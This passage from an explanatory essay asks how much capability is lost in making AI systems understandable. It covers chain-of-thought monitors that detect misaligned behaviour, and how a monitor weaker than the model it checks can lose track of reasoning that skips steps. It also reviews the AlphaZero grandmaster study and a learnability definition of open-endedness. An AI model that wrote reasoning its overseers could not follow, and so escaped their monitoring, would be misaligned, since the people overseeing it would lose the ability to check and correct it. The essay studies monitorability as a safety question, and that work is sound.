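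To measure how much capability is lost by making Astra easier to monitor, researchers would need to train a second version to be as easy to monitor as Sol and test what it could no longer do. OpenAI does mention the "significant compute cost" of checking all of Astra's work with tools that detect misaligned behaviour, but that compute runs the monitor and would be needed even if Astra's reasoning were perfectly clear.

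### When the reader falls behind

OpenAI also tested many monitors, at several levels of reasoning effort, on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger monitors generally did better, and those that could reason improved when they reasoned for longer. In a separate test with o4-mini, extra effort helped monitors more when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and answers. Some of what looks like poor monitorability is therefore a limit of the monitor, and a developer can overcome part of it by using a larger monitor or letting it reason for longer.

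Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that leaves 2 × 2 = 4 out of a long multiplication. This does no harm, because a monitor that also knows this fact can follow the rest. But which steps seem too obvious to write down depends on the writer. A much more capable model might skip a lemma that takes a mathematician a week to prove, leaving reasoning that is complete by its own standards but that the reader can't follow.

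A developer can fill such gaps by training the model to write for a weaker reader, but only within limits. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, training broke down when the verifier was too small. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. This is a judgement about the direction of the field, not an estimate of how much capability people would have to give up to close the gap.

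### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can also get better at understanding a system's outputs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked in its hidden representation for ideas that people didn't already have. They searched for patterns that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human games and a weaker network could learn it from example positions.

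Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the new ones. AlphaZero lost no strength, because it had finished training before anyone looked for the concepts, but the grandmasters had to spend time studying them.

The gain is encouraging but hard to interpret. The study had four players and a modest number of puzzles, and some of the gain could come from practice with the format. It measured whether players found AlphaZero's move, which can't be converted into rating points or a share of the program's strength. A player who has learned an idea still has to notice when it applies in a real game, under time pressure and without being told that the position is a puzzle.

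The selection of patterns matters even more, because the researchers discarded any that the weaker network couldn't learn. The grandmasters therefore saw only ideas that had already proved teachable. If most of AlphaZero's advantage lies in the discarded patterns, or in many small judgements that form no pattern at all, people could master every remaining concept and still be much weaker than AlphaZero.

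### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) builds a similar requirement into its definition of open-endedness. A system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if the observer's predictions, based on the products seen so far, get worse for products further in the future. They are learnable if seeing more of the system's history improves those predictions.

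A program that prints random digits fails the test, since the earlier digits don't help anyone predict the next one. A program that prints the same proof every day also fails, because nothing it prints is new after the first day. Chess games by a steadily improving engine could pass if the observer can learn from them.

Learnability here is a weaker requirement than understanding, since an observer may predict moves without knowing why they are good. It also depends on the observer, so the same engine could be open-ended for a grandmaster but merely unpredictable to a beginner.

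Hughes and colleagues argue for a direction of research and don't measure what a system loses if it has to stay learnable. Their definition doesn't require a loss, because it describes a sequence of products without limiting how good any of them can be. But training a system for learnability would cause a loss if the system then avoided strong discoveries that its observer couldn't learn from.

Chess would be a good place to test whether the cost grows. A researcher could train two copies of an engine with equal computing, rewarding the first only for winning and the second also when a weaker network learns from its games, and play them against each other at several stages of training. The rules of chess don't get harder as the engines improve, so if the second engine fell further behind at each stage while the weaker network stayed the same, the likely cause would be the growing difference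 in ability between that engine and the network. If the second engine caught up when paired with a stronger network, that would support the explanation.
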